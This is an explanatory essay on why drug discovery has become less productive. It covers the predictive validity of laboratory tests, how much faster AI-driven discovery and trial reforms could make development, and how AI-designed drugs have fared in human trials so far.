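Scannell, Bosley and colleagues measured a test's reliability by r, the correlation between its results and how well compounds work in patients. Over much of the range they examined, raising r by 0.1 increased the share of good picks more than testing ten times as many compounds did. In some conditions it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022) gives an example in which one compound in 1,000 is good enough to be a medicine and a company takes forward the best of every 10,000 it tests. If r is 0.4,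 5% of its picks are good, and if r is 0.5, 10% are. To reach 10% without a better test, the company would have to test about 40 times as many compounds.

The simplified version would put that number at about 80. It exaggerates because it counts only the average pick. A poor test leaves more uncertainty about each pick, so a few more picks succeed by luck when the threshold for success is far above the average pick. The worked example still holds, though. If one compound in 1,000 is good enough, about 10% of picks succeed with the better test on 1,000 compounds, and about 11% with the worse test on a million.

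Testing more compounds helps a great deal when r is high but hardly at all when r is very low. In a talk also titled *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell compared the industry's habits between the 1980s and the early 2000s to running around a desert at great speed "with a very bad compass". He told Lubroth that the best combination is a good test that is also fast.

Real projects use several tests in a row, but a series of weak tests does not easily replace one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of compounds pass each test and a tenth are good enough for patients. With one test with an r of 0.9, the company had to screen 14 compounds per success. With two tests with an r of 0.7 it had to screen 33, and with three with an r of 0.6 it had to screen 70. A larger share of the compounds that passed the weaker tests were also bad. Adding a second test can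 even make the choice worse if its results correlate closely with the first test's results but only loosely with results in patients.

Mediocre tests help most when they go wrong for different reasons, which Scannell calls "uncorrelated wrongness". He says this persuaded him to co-found Etheros, which develops drugs for degenerative brain diseases. Its compounds had worked in 12 blinded studies in macaques, pigs, rats and mice, where the causes of nerve damage ranged from crushed spines to faulty genes.

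### What the result depends on

The model assumes that companies have a great many compounds to choose from and that fewer than about one in ten would work in patients. These assumptions fit laboratory research but not Phase III, where more than half of drugs succeed.

Picks succeed much less often when good compounds are rarer. If r is 0.5 and the company picks the best of every 10,000 compounds, the model's formula gives a success rate of about 35% when one compound in 100 is good enough, 10% when one in 1,000 is, and 0.4% when one in 100,000 is. So when cheap, effective drugs raise the standard in a field, the same tests do worse.

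The result also depends on the assumption of bell curves. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and report that the results were often similar, sometimes identical, and sometimes different in predictable ways. In the simplified version, a longer search would help more if exceptional scores were less rare than on a bell curve. With an exponential distribution, and an expected effect that is still r times the score, testing a million compounds instead of 1,000 would make up for a fall in r from 0.6 to 0.29, compared with a fall to 0.4 on a bell curve.

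Other simplifications in the model make large libraries look more useful than they are. The model uses the same r for all compounds, but a test that separates hopeless compounds from promising ones may still be bad at ranking the best. In drug screens, compounds that interfere with the test end up among the top scorers, and a larger library contains more of them. Chemists also tend to make compounds that resemble each other, so a library of a million offers fewer than a million independent chances.

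A gain of 0.1 in r is worth less when r is already high and the trial passes many drugs. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) modelled a single trial that 39% of drugs pass. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 made a passing drug 18% more likely to be profitable, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 made it only 1.5% more likely. Only about 2% of the drugs in this example could ever be profitable, so a trial that passes 39% of them lets through mostly unprofitable drugs, however good it is. A high r is most useful when the company also passes few drugs.

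The model's biggest weakness is that researchers hardly ever know r. To measure it, they would have to give patients a representative sample of compounds, including those the tests rejected, and they would need hundreds of compounds to tell an r of 0.5 from an r of 0.7. The values in these examples are therefore illustrations. The model shows that small differences in r could matter enormously, but it is not evidence that they did.

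Toxicity is easier to study, because every drug goes through toxicity tests before trials. In his talk, Scannell showed data from one of the best laboratory tests for liver damage available around 2017. Its results correlated only weakly with the FDA's ranking of how much the drugs harm patients' livers.

### Good tests and bad ones

Infected mice were a good test for antibacterial drugs because the bacterium a drug attacks is the same in a mouse as in a patient, and because the drug has to survive in a living body to reach it. In 1932 Gerhard Domagk, at the German company Bayer, was testing a few hundred dyes and similar compounds on mice with streptococcal infections. One dye did nothing to bacteria in a dish but protected the mice, because the body converts it into its active form. A related dye became Prontosil, the first widely useful antibacterial drug.

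Decades later, companies screened far more compounds against single bacterial proteins and got almost nothing. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds, chosen with an r of 0.8, is more likely to work than the best of ten million chosen with an r of 0.2. In the simplified version, the expected effects are

0.8 × 2.75 = 2.20
0.2 × 5.30 = 1.06

and the worse test would need more than 10^27 compounds to catch up. But nobody measured these values of r. The two searches also differed in other ways, because the later one used libraries that suited bacteria badly and looked for drugs that kill many species. The researchers reply that Domagk's choice of compounds was limited too, and that companies found many such broad-spectrum drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s with tests he would have recognised. Even so, GARDP's screen on living bacteria produced no lead, so a more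 realistic test is not always enough.

Researchers studying high blood pressure had a strain of rat that develops the condition on its own. They could measure the rats' blood pressure, which is also what doctors measure in patients.

Hepatitis C gives the clearest evidence that a new test can make it possible to develop drugs for a disease. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989, but it barely grew in laboratory cells, so chemists had no practical way to see whether a compound stopped it. In 1999 Volker Lohmann and colleagues made a "replicon", a shortened copy of the virus's genetic material that multiplies inside liver cells. Companies used replicons to improve all the first drugs that attack the virus directly. Those drugs replaced a gruelling and unreliable treatment with pills that cure nearly everyone who takes them. The replicon was less lifelike than the whole virus, but it included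 the process the drugs had to stop.

The usual tests of Alzheimer's drugs leave out much of what harms patients. Researchers often use mice engineered to build up amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. The mice develop plaques but lose few brain cells, whereas people with advanced disease have lost many. Such mice can show whether a drug clears plaques. Lecanemab, which the FDA approved in 2023, clears them, but in its main trial it slowed patients' decline by only about a quarter over 18 months.

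Tests for finding cancer drugs have worked well for a few cancers and badly for most solid tumours. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on mouse leukaemias, which grow fast. Some human blood cancers double in size in one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The drugs of that era mainly killed dividing cells, so these tests found treatments that cure childhood leukaemia but do much less for slow-growing tumours.

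Newer drugs aimed at single cancer genes had a similar problem. An advanced tumour contains groups of cells with different mutations, and some groups survive the drug. The pieces of human tumours that researchers graft into mice are usually too small to contain that variety, at about a thousandth of the size of a small early tumour. In 2010 researchers engineered mice whose tumours had unstable chromosomes, as many human tumours do. In these mice, switching off the gene that had started the cancer lost most of its benefit. By 2018 only about 5% of Americans with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from a drug aimed at a cancer gene.

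Sometimes the fault is in how researchers use the animals. By 2007 they had found signs of benefit in animals for at least 883 stroke drugs and tried 97 of them in patients, but only aspirin and one clot-dissolving drug clearly worked. Researchers gave tirilazad, which failed in patients, a median of 10 minutes after the stroke in animal studies but five hours after it in human trials.

### Why good tests fall out of use

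The hypertensive rat still works, but cheap blood-pressure drugs have left companies little reason to use it. In the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*, Scannell says that each new blood-pressure drug lowers the value of undiscovered ones, whereas burning a barrel of oil does not make the oil still in the ground less valuable.

Bad tests survive partly because there aren't better ones, and partly because few people will criticise them. Scientists very rarely told Scannell that the tests in their own field were rubbish, because they feared that managers would cut their programmes. A review of 28 documents used to persuade doctors to enrol patients in a first trial found that fewer than a third justified the choice of animal test, and none compared it with the alternatives. In 2018 companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in trials.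 According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers the tests used to choose those compounds inadequate.

This cycle could explain why faster tools helped so little, but it is less able to explain why the number of drugs per dollar fell a hundredfold. If a lower r cancels out a larger library, the success rate in trials stays the same, so companies pay for just as many failures per approved drug. Between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials have failed since 1963, so the success rate can have fallen by little more than half, which accounts for only about one of the nearly seven halvings in drugs per dollar. Most of the decline must therefore come from higher spending on each drug that enters trials. Bad tests may have added to that spending, since companies need larger trials to detect the small benefits of weak drugs, but so did competition from generics and stricter rules.

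### Who pays for a better test?

Scannell and colleagues estimate that a large company could gain hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering Phase I if all its work before human trials, taken together, had an r of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The estimate comes from a model of a typical company, and Scannell's consultancy has clients that sell tests used in this work. But failed trials cost so much that even a far smaller gain would justify a large investment.

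Companies invest less than this suggests because their rivals would share the benefit. Suppose a company builds a better model of a cancer and uses it to find a new target. It can patent its drug, but once it publishes the first good results in patients, rivals know that the target works and can design their own drugs for it without paying for the model. Scannell told Lubroth that cancer researchers had given him this reason for not building better models.

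If a model costs $300 million to build and is worth $100 million to each of ten companies, the industry would gain $700 million from it, but no company would build it alone. A new compound is a safer investment because a patent keeps rivals from copying it. Gilead made so much money from the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir that US senators investigated the price. Scannell and colleagues remark that few politicians have heard of replicons, the cell-based tests used to develop such drugs.

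The standard method of valuing a drug also hides the benefit of a better test. Analysts multiply the drug's future profits by its chance of passing each stage, then subtract the expected costs. Mellnik and Scannell object that this chance mixes good drugs that pass with bad drugs that pass. Scannell proposes separating them:

chance of passing = P(good) × (share of good drugs that pass) + P(bad) × (share of bad drugs that pass)

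Suppose that 20% of drugs entering Phase II are good. One trial design passes 60% of the good drugs and 35% of the bad ones, and another passes 90% and 27.5%:

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40
0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.40

The standard method values both designs equally because 40% of drugs pass under either one. But 30% of the drugs that pass under the first design are good, compared with 45% under the second, and the company is about to spend a great deal on Phase III.

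Some companies avoid the problem by choosing diseases that are easier to model. Vertex and Regeneron, for example, concentrate on diseases with very strong human genetic evidence, according to Drug Target Review. This does little for patients with depression or Alzheimer's disease, for which genetics has been less helpful. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same disease share the cost of better tests, as long as competition law allows it. An industry consortium has already agreed on what a good laboratory model of liver damage should do, including how much of certain liver products it should make and which known toxic drugs it should detect.

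The US National Institute of Mental Health funded a project on anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, which is common in depression. Its researchers decided what to measure, a change in brain activity when people expect a reward, before they chose a drug. In a trial of about 90 people, the drug moved that activity towards normal, and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, took it into larger trials in depression. In March 2025 Johnson & Johnson ended the Phase III programme because the drug did not work well enough. The drug had affected the brain as intended, but the brain scans were a poor guide to whether patients would feel better.

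## How much time would instant discovery save, and can trials be shortened?

Better tests would help companies choose drugs that work, but companies that sell AI for drug discovery more often promise speed. They say their software can design a molecule in weeks instead of years. Most of a drug's development comes after the molecule is designed, which limits how much time faster design can save.

### Twelve years minus five

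Suppose a drug takes 12 years to go from first idea to approval, with five years for discovery and animal testing and seven for trials and review. If the first five years shrank to nothing, the process would speed up by a factor of

12 ÷ (12 − 5) = 1.7

Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. To get drugs to patients ten times as fast, companies would have to cut the whole process, including trials, from 12 years to 1.2.

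Published timelines give similar or smaller speedups. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly estimated that each drug takes 13.5 years, 5.5 of them before the first trial. Removing those 5.5 years would also make the process 1.7 times as fast. Sertkaya's model has just under ten years in total and only 31 months of non-clinical work, so removing that work would make the process about 1.35 times as fast.

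The factor describes how soon each drug arrives, not how many arrive. If discovery became instant tomorrow, about five years' worth of candidates would be ready for trials at once. After those had gone through trials, approvals would return to the old rate unless companies also ran more trials or a larger share of their drugs worked.

Instant discovery helps more in fields where researchers need several attempts. Suppose two drugs in a row fail at the end of Phase II, a little over four years after their trials began, and researchers start each new drug only after the last one fails. A successful third attempt would arrive after

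9.25 + 9.25 + 12 = 30.5 years at the current pace
4.25 + 4.25 + 7 = 15.5 years with instant discovery

That is a factor of two, but the real gain would usually be smaller because companies rarely wait for one drug to fail before starting the next.

### Which success rate matters most

AI could also help by designing safer molecules, which would pass Phase I more often, or by choosing better targets, which would show up in Phase II. With Chancellor's success rates, 6.7% of the candidates that enter Phase I win approval. Raising Phase I success from 47% to 85%, or doubling Phase II success from 28% to 56%, would give

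0.850 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.120
0.473 × 0.560 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.134

The two results are fairly close, but their costs are not, because a drug that passes Phase I and fails Phase II costs another $21 million. The table combines these success rates with Sertkaya's costs for each stage, in 2018 dollars and without the cost of capital. Chancellor's success rates are lower than the ones Sertkaya used, so the total is higher than the $516 million given earlier.

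| Change | Approvals per 1,000 candidates | Drugs entering Phase II per approval | Cash cost per approval ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 7.1 | 735 |
| Phase I success rises to 85% | 120 | 7.1 | 573 |
| Phase II success doubles | 134 | 3.5 | 478 |
| Non-clinical work is free | 67 | 7.1 | 475 |
| Trials cost a tenth as much | 67 | 7.1 | 310 |

Doubling Phase II success saves about $100 million more per approval than the improvement in Phase I. Some of the Phase I gain may also be lost later, because safe molecules that act on the wrong target would still fail in Phase II and lower the success rate there.

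Making non-clinical work free would save as much money as doubling the Phase II success rate. That is a point in favour of faster discovery, although the cost of non-clinical work is the least certain number in the calculation. Companies would still need seven Phase II programmes for every approval, so free discovery would help much less if patients and hospitals are scarcer than money.

Paul and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model that included the cost of capital. They estimated that each new drug cost $1.78 billion. Raising Phase II success from 34% to 50% cut this to $1.33 billion, and lowering it to 25% raised it to $2.3 billion. Success in Phases II and III affected the cost more than anything else they varied. A 2026 article led by Bender in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage. Its co-author Shaywitz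 (2026) reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that better clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect, yet much AI work still goes into finding molecules that bind.

These analyses agree partly because they share a structure. Any model that multiplies success rates will show larger gains from improving the stage with the lowest rate, which has the most room to improve, and late stages, where each failure costs more. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that a company could double Phase II success.

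### Cheap trials and cheap discovery together

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist and writer, argues that clinical development is the main reason drugs have become so expensive and that policy could do more about it than technology. In support of her view, The Century of Biology cites George Yancopoulos, a founder of the drug company Regeneron, who said a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. The essay then raises the question of whether approvals could rise from about 50 a year to 500 if trials cost a tenth as much and many were five times faster.

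Based on the figures in the table, making trials ten times cheaper would yield about 2.4 times as many drugs per dollar, or around 120 a year on today's budgets. Non-clinical work would then account for most of the cost. If that work were free, the cost per approval would fall to about $50 million, and the same money would buy nearly 15 times as many drugs as today. Cheap discovery is therefore worth far more once trials are cheap, provided enough patients volunteer.

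### What determines how long a trial takes

The length of a trial is roughly

start-up + recruitment + follow-up of the last patient + analysis

Trial start-up is mostly administration. At each hospital, an ethics committee has to approve the plan, lawyers have to agree on a contract and budget, and staff need training. According to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US health department, ethics approval and contracts can add up to 13 months after the FDA's 30-day check of a company's application. The US National Cancer Institute recommends opening a trial site within 90 days, but some data show it takes well over 160. Companies also lose time before they apply. They submit their application an average of 380 days after asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting, partly because they run studies the agency does not yet need.

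Recruitment depends on the number of hospitals and how quickly each one finds patients:

months of recruitment = patients ÷ (hospitals × patients per hospital per month)

An average Phase III trial has 630 patients. If 60 hospitals each enrol one patient every two months, recruitment takes 21 months. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing. Doctors often don't know which trials their patients could join, the entry rules exclude many people, and the nearest trial may be far away. Changes to the plan during a trial cause further delays, and an earlier HHS study found that 45% of these changes were at least partly avoidable.

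Follow-up is harder to shorten because its length depends on the disease. If patients have to take a drug for a year before anyone can judge it, the trial has to continue for a year after the last patient joins. With six months of start-up, 21 of recruitment, 12 of follow-up and three of analysis, a trial lasts 42 months. Halving everything except follow-up would shorten it to 27 months, and eliminating the other stages would still leave 12.

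### Waiting for enough heart attacks

Many trials last until a fixed number of patients have had a heart attack, died or suffered some other event. A standard approximation for a trial with two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect is

events needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln HR)²

The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. A drug that prevents a fifth of heart attacks has an HR of 0.8, so its trial needs about 840 events. A trial of a drug that prevents half of heart attacks needs about 90. If 10,000 patients join on the same day and 3% of those on the comparison treatment have an event each year, the first trial would take about three years and the second about five months.

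More money can shorten this wait by paying for 20,000 patients, who would produce the events twice as fast. But it helps much less when a drug's benefit develops slowly. In the lecanemab trial, patients with early Alzheimer's disease took the drug or a placebo for 18 months. If the gap between the groups grows steadily, it is a third as wide after six months as after 18. By the formula used earlier for blood-pressure pills, a six-month trial would need about nine times as many people, if their results varied as much. It also wouldn't show whether the benefit lasts. Shaywitz similarly points out that computing power cannot make a brain disease progress faster.

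After the trial, the FDA normally takes about ten months to review an application after accepting it, or six for a drug with priority. Companies can shorten this stage by sending sections of the application as they finish them.

### Trials that went fast

The Covid-19 vaccines came close to a test of instant discovery. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on the design of their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. Design took two days out of about eleven months. That speed depended on years of earlier work on messenger RNA and on the spike proteins of related viruses.

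The Covid-19 vaccine trials were fast because governments paid companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, the companies overlapped their trial phases, and the virus was so common that cases accumulated quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in their main trial, starting in late July. By November they had counted 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. Because the effect was so large, 170 cases were enough to show it. To assess safety, the FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the second dose.

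The British RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for hospital patients with Covid-19, shows how much of the usual delay is administrative. Its organisers at Oxford enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the plan. Doctors and nurses in about 175 ordinary hospitals ran the trial during routine care, using a short form and a website that assigned treatments at random. The researchers took much of the other data from national health records. Measuring the main outcome, whether a patient was still alive, took 28 days.

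In June 2020, less than 100 days after the RECOVERY trial began, its researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced Covid-19 deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not. Patients who did not need oxygen gained nothing and may have done worse, a difference that a small trial would have missed. Two FDA officials later reviewed Covid-19 drug trials and found that only about 5% of the treatment groups belonged to trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. But RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack, since doctors had used dexamethasone for decades and knew its safety well, and patients died or survived the disease within weeks.

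Trials need few patients when a drug has a very large effect. The first patient took the leukaemia drug imatinib in June 1998. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients with early-stage disease who took an adequate dose. The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001, before any large randomised trial had finished, because blood counts in patients at that stage almost never returned to normal on their own after older treatments had failed.

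Trials can also be shorter if regulators accept a marker that predicts the benefit. Regulators judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood after 24 or 48 weeks, instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS. The FDA approved the PCSK9 antibodies in 2015 because they lowered LDL cholesterol. About two years later, a trial of more than 27,000 patients showed that one of them prevented heart attacks.

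Markers that work this well are rare, since researchers can prove their value only by following patients to the outcome the markers are meant to predict. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017, mostly based on markers such as tumour shrinkage. Only 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at Merck, writes that even persuading a company to abandon a drug because of a marker took a great deal of evidence, and that regulators ask for much more.

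Trials of drugs never before tested in people start faster abroad than in the US. HHS reports that Australian researchers can begin a trial within 70 days of submitting the final plan, and that China requires applicants to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying. In the US, the delay can be up to 13 months. Cutting it to about two months would save at most 11 months, or about 8% of a 12-year process. The gain matters more to a small company that runs out of money while it waits.

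### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The US government has begun trying to remove many of these delays, partly because companies are moving early trials to China. In June 2026 HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms across several agencies. Most of the reforms are still drafts, pilots or proposals.

| Reform | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Fewer manufacturing data before Phase I | FDA published its expectations in June 2026 |
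| Outside experts help prepare applications to begin trials | FDA took applications for the pilot until 30 October 2026 |
| One main trial plus supporting evidence | Draft guidance; comments closed on 22 September 2026 |
| Less animal testing | Draft guidance in December 2025, March 2026 and May 2026 |
| One ethics committee for all hospitals in a trial | FDA is considering a rule |
| Trial data sent to the FDA as they arrive | Two trial studies, with AstraZeneca and Amgen |
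| Trials without separate phases | Government agency asked for proposals on 30 September 2026 |

The manufacturing change may help soonest. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what the agency needs at that stage. Even if a company saved the full 12 months and cut another 11 months from start-up, a 12-year process would speed up by a factor of only 1.2.

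In the FDA's pilot for applications (FDA, 2026), research institutions will help companies prepare their material, and the agency will review each part as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole file. Ropes & Gray (2026), a US law firm, warns that working with an institution also takes time, which could offset some of the savings. Schell, in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, notes that nobody has yet shown that sending data to the agency in real time shortens development.

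The change to the evidence rules drew the most attention. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would by default require one main trial instead of two. BioSpace's *FDA Will Now Default to One Clinical Trial for Drug Applications* reports that companies would still need supporting evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results in related diseases. Former officials objected to how the agency made the decision (Al-Faruque 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The June draft guidance lists one trial plus supporting evidence as the first option, but Ropes & Gray point out that it does not explicitly make this the default. They add that the guidance may mostly describe what the FDA already does, since many recent drugs won approval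 with a single main trial.

Dropping a trial saves more money than time, because companies usually run their main trials side by side. Each trial costs about $33 million, and nearly two drugs enter Phase III for each approval, so running one fewer trial per drug would cut the cost per approval by about 9%.

The most ambitious project is SURPASS, run by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk health research. It will support teams for five years to test drugs in trials with no gaps between phases and to analyse data as they arrive. Owens (2026) reports in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* that the project's manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Axios she saw no reason not to aim for a tenfold cut in the cost of clinical development and at least a halving of its duration. IQVIA found that the gaps between phases grew by three months in a single year. HHS is also considering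 ending the traditional system of phases, according to Jensen (2026) in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*.

Teslo's campaign, Clinical Trial Abundance, has argued for similar changes since 2024. Its proposals include faster permission for small early trials, as in Australia, and more large, simple trials in ordinary hospitals, like RECOVERY. Britain has also overhauled its clinical trial rules, and the new regulations took effect in April 2026.

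How much of this happens depends on the FDA, which is in some disorder. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, left on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The agency also had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

### AI in recruitment and paperwork

AI could shorten trials under the existing rules. In 2024 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published TrialGPT, a system that uses a language model to compare patients' records with trials' entry rules. In a small test, it cut the time doctors spent on screening by about 40%. If such tools helped every hospital in the earlier example find twice as many patients, recruitment would take about 10 months instead of 21, and the whole trial about 31 instead of 42.

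Hospitals may not be able to treat the extra patients, however. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor, expects AI to help mainly with statistics and with writing documents for the FDA, and much less with opening hundreds of sites and enrolling patients at them (his comments appear in Primack and Rychlewski (2026), *AI is not yet driving drug development*). He may be too pessimistic, because much of the work of opening a site is contracts, budgets and forms, which language models handle well. One of the projects ARPA-H announced alongside SURPASS will use AI to prepare hospitals that have never hosted a trial. The hospital's lawyers and ethics committee still have to agree before a site can open, though.

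### What faster trials might miss

Relying on one trial instead of two would let more useless drugs through. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a one-in-40 chance of passing a trial by luck, and a one-in-1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose that 1,000 drugs for a difficult disease reach Phase III and 100 of them work. If a trial detects 90% of the good drugs, one trial passes

90 good drugs and 900 ÷ 40 ≈ 22 useless ones

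so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. Two trials pass 81 good drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. A single trial can be as convincing as two if it has to meet a stricter statistical standard, but it then needs nearly twice as many patients, which removes most of the savings. The FDA's draft guidance asks for either a highly persuasive trial or strong supporting evidence, so the risk depends on how strictly its reviewers apply those words.

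A drug can also improve an early marker while harming patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. US researchers finally compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Although the drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

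Some harms take a long time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial in which it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. The difference became clear only after 18 months, although later analyses suggested the risk began earlier. Other harms are too rare for a trial of normal size to detect. By June 2021, US health officials had recorded about 41 cases of heart inflammation per million second doses of the mRNA vaccines in males aged 12 to 29. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, a trial would have had to vaccinate about 73,000 males in that age group. A longer trial of the usual size would have missed this harm too, so for such rare harms, monitoring after approval matters more than the length of the trial.

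Supporters of reform reply that delays also cause deaths, though the victims are harder to identify. England's health service estimated in March 2021 that dexamethasone had saved a million lives worldwide. Many of those patients would have died if the RECOVERY trial had taken the usual time to start. This is a strong argument for cutting paperwork, which protects nobody when dozens of committees review the same plan, but a weaker one for shortening follow-up or enrolling fewer patients.

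Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, which uses AI to plan trials, raises a different objection. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), he says that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success", because companies often design their trials badly.

Cutting animal tests is a harder case, because the tests can both miss dangers and raise false alarms. In March 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys at a dose 500 times higher. Within hours all six were critically ill and needed intensive care to survive. The monkeys' immune cells had not reacted to the drug as human cells do, so more testing in monkeys would not have helped. The doctors had also dosed the men only minutes apart, and a longer interval would have spared most of them. In response,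 European regulators advised companies to base the first dose of risky drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people. In June 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on calculating that dose with mathematical models of the body, as part of its move away from animal studies.

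## How have drugs designed with AI done in human trials so far?

Shorter trials would help every drug, however it was designed. AI companies have mostly promised to reach human trials sooner and with better molecules. Patients have been taking some of their drugs for several years, so the results can now be compared with those promises.

### What the companies promised

Andrew Hopkins founded Exscientia in Scotland in 2012. In January 2020 Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon announced that DSP-1181, their drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was about to enter trials. They had spent less than 12 months on research that normally takes four and a half years. Hopkins told the BBC that AI might be creating all new drugs by the end of the decade.

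Two more companies started in 2013. Recursion, in Salt Lake City, set out to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. BenevolentAI, in London, said in 2018 that its software could cut four years from early discovery and make drug development 60% more efficient than the industry average. Insilico Medicine followed in 2014. It reports getting from a chosen target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. That work usually takes four to six years, according to Santoro (2026) in the University of Chicago's ProMarket.

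Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with the successors to AlphaFold. He wants it to produce "dozens of drugs each year", according to *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Primack and Rychlewski cite a PitchBook estimate that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade.

### What counts as an AI drug

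No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* was last updated, on 18 November 2026. This holds under most definitions of such a drug, but there is no agreed definition, and several drugs are borderline cases.

AI had no part in designing baricitinib, an arthritis pill that Eli Lilly was already selling when the pandemic began. But in February 2020 BenevolentAI's scientists used their AI software to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and proposed baricitinib. It reduced deaths in the RECOVERY trial, where 12% of hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those on usual care. The FDA approved it for Covid-19 in 2022.

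On 29 July 2026 China conditionally approved WLU6937, a Covid-19 pill. TMTPost's *AI制药2026* ("AI drugmaking 2026"), an article on a Chinese technology news site, explains how researchers at Westlake University found it. They used ordinary virtual screening to pick several dozen compounds that might block the virus's main protease, tested them, and trained a model on the results. They also searched a DNA-encoded library of 49 billion compounds and found about a hundred promising molecules. AI narrowed the choice to nine within days, six of which blocked the enzyme strongly. The project took six months to find its candidate and three and a half years to finish its trials. That is quick, but Pfizer's pill against the same protease went from first synthesis to US authorisation in about 17 months. Pfizer started from an older compound that chemists had designed by conventional methods.

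AI can also choose what goes into a treatment for one patient. Merck and Moderna sequence a patient's tumour, and an algorithm selects up to 34 of its mutations for a personalised mRNA vaccine. In 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine, given with Merck's drug Keytruda, had met its goals in a Phase III melanoma trial, with fewer patients' cancers coming back or spreading. Primack and Rychlewski consider this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, though they see it as using AI to make decisions about individuals rather than to develop drugs in general.

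The number of AI drugs in trials depends on what counts as one. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, these included vaccines, old drugs with new uses, and ordinary compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug firms, reports that even under this broad definition only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%, counted as AI-discovered. A Chinese database cited by TMTPost listed 179 AI-driven programmes in trials by June 2026, up from four in 2017, with nine in Phase III. The field has clearly grown, but comparing the 2024 and 2026 totals does not show how fast, because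 they use different definitions.

### Thirty-four results

Most claims about the success of AI drugs come from the 2024 analysis. By December 2023, 24 of the compounds it covered had completed Phase I and ten had completed Phase II. The table also shows the range of true success rates compatible with each result (the 95% confidence interval).

| Phase | AI drugs that succeeded | Success rate | Compatible range | Industry rate used for comparison |
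|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 30–40% |

The Phase I result is hard to attribute to luck, since even the low end of its range is above the industry's. The Phase II result is weak evidence, because at Chancellor's industry-wide success rate of 28%, ten ordinary drugs would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

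*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path* and TMTPost both note that about half of the AI drugs were for cancer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives recent failure rates for cancer drugs that imply success rates of 35% in Phase I and 21% in Phase II. The AI drugs look somewhat better against those rates than they do in the table.

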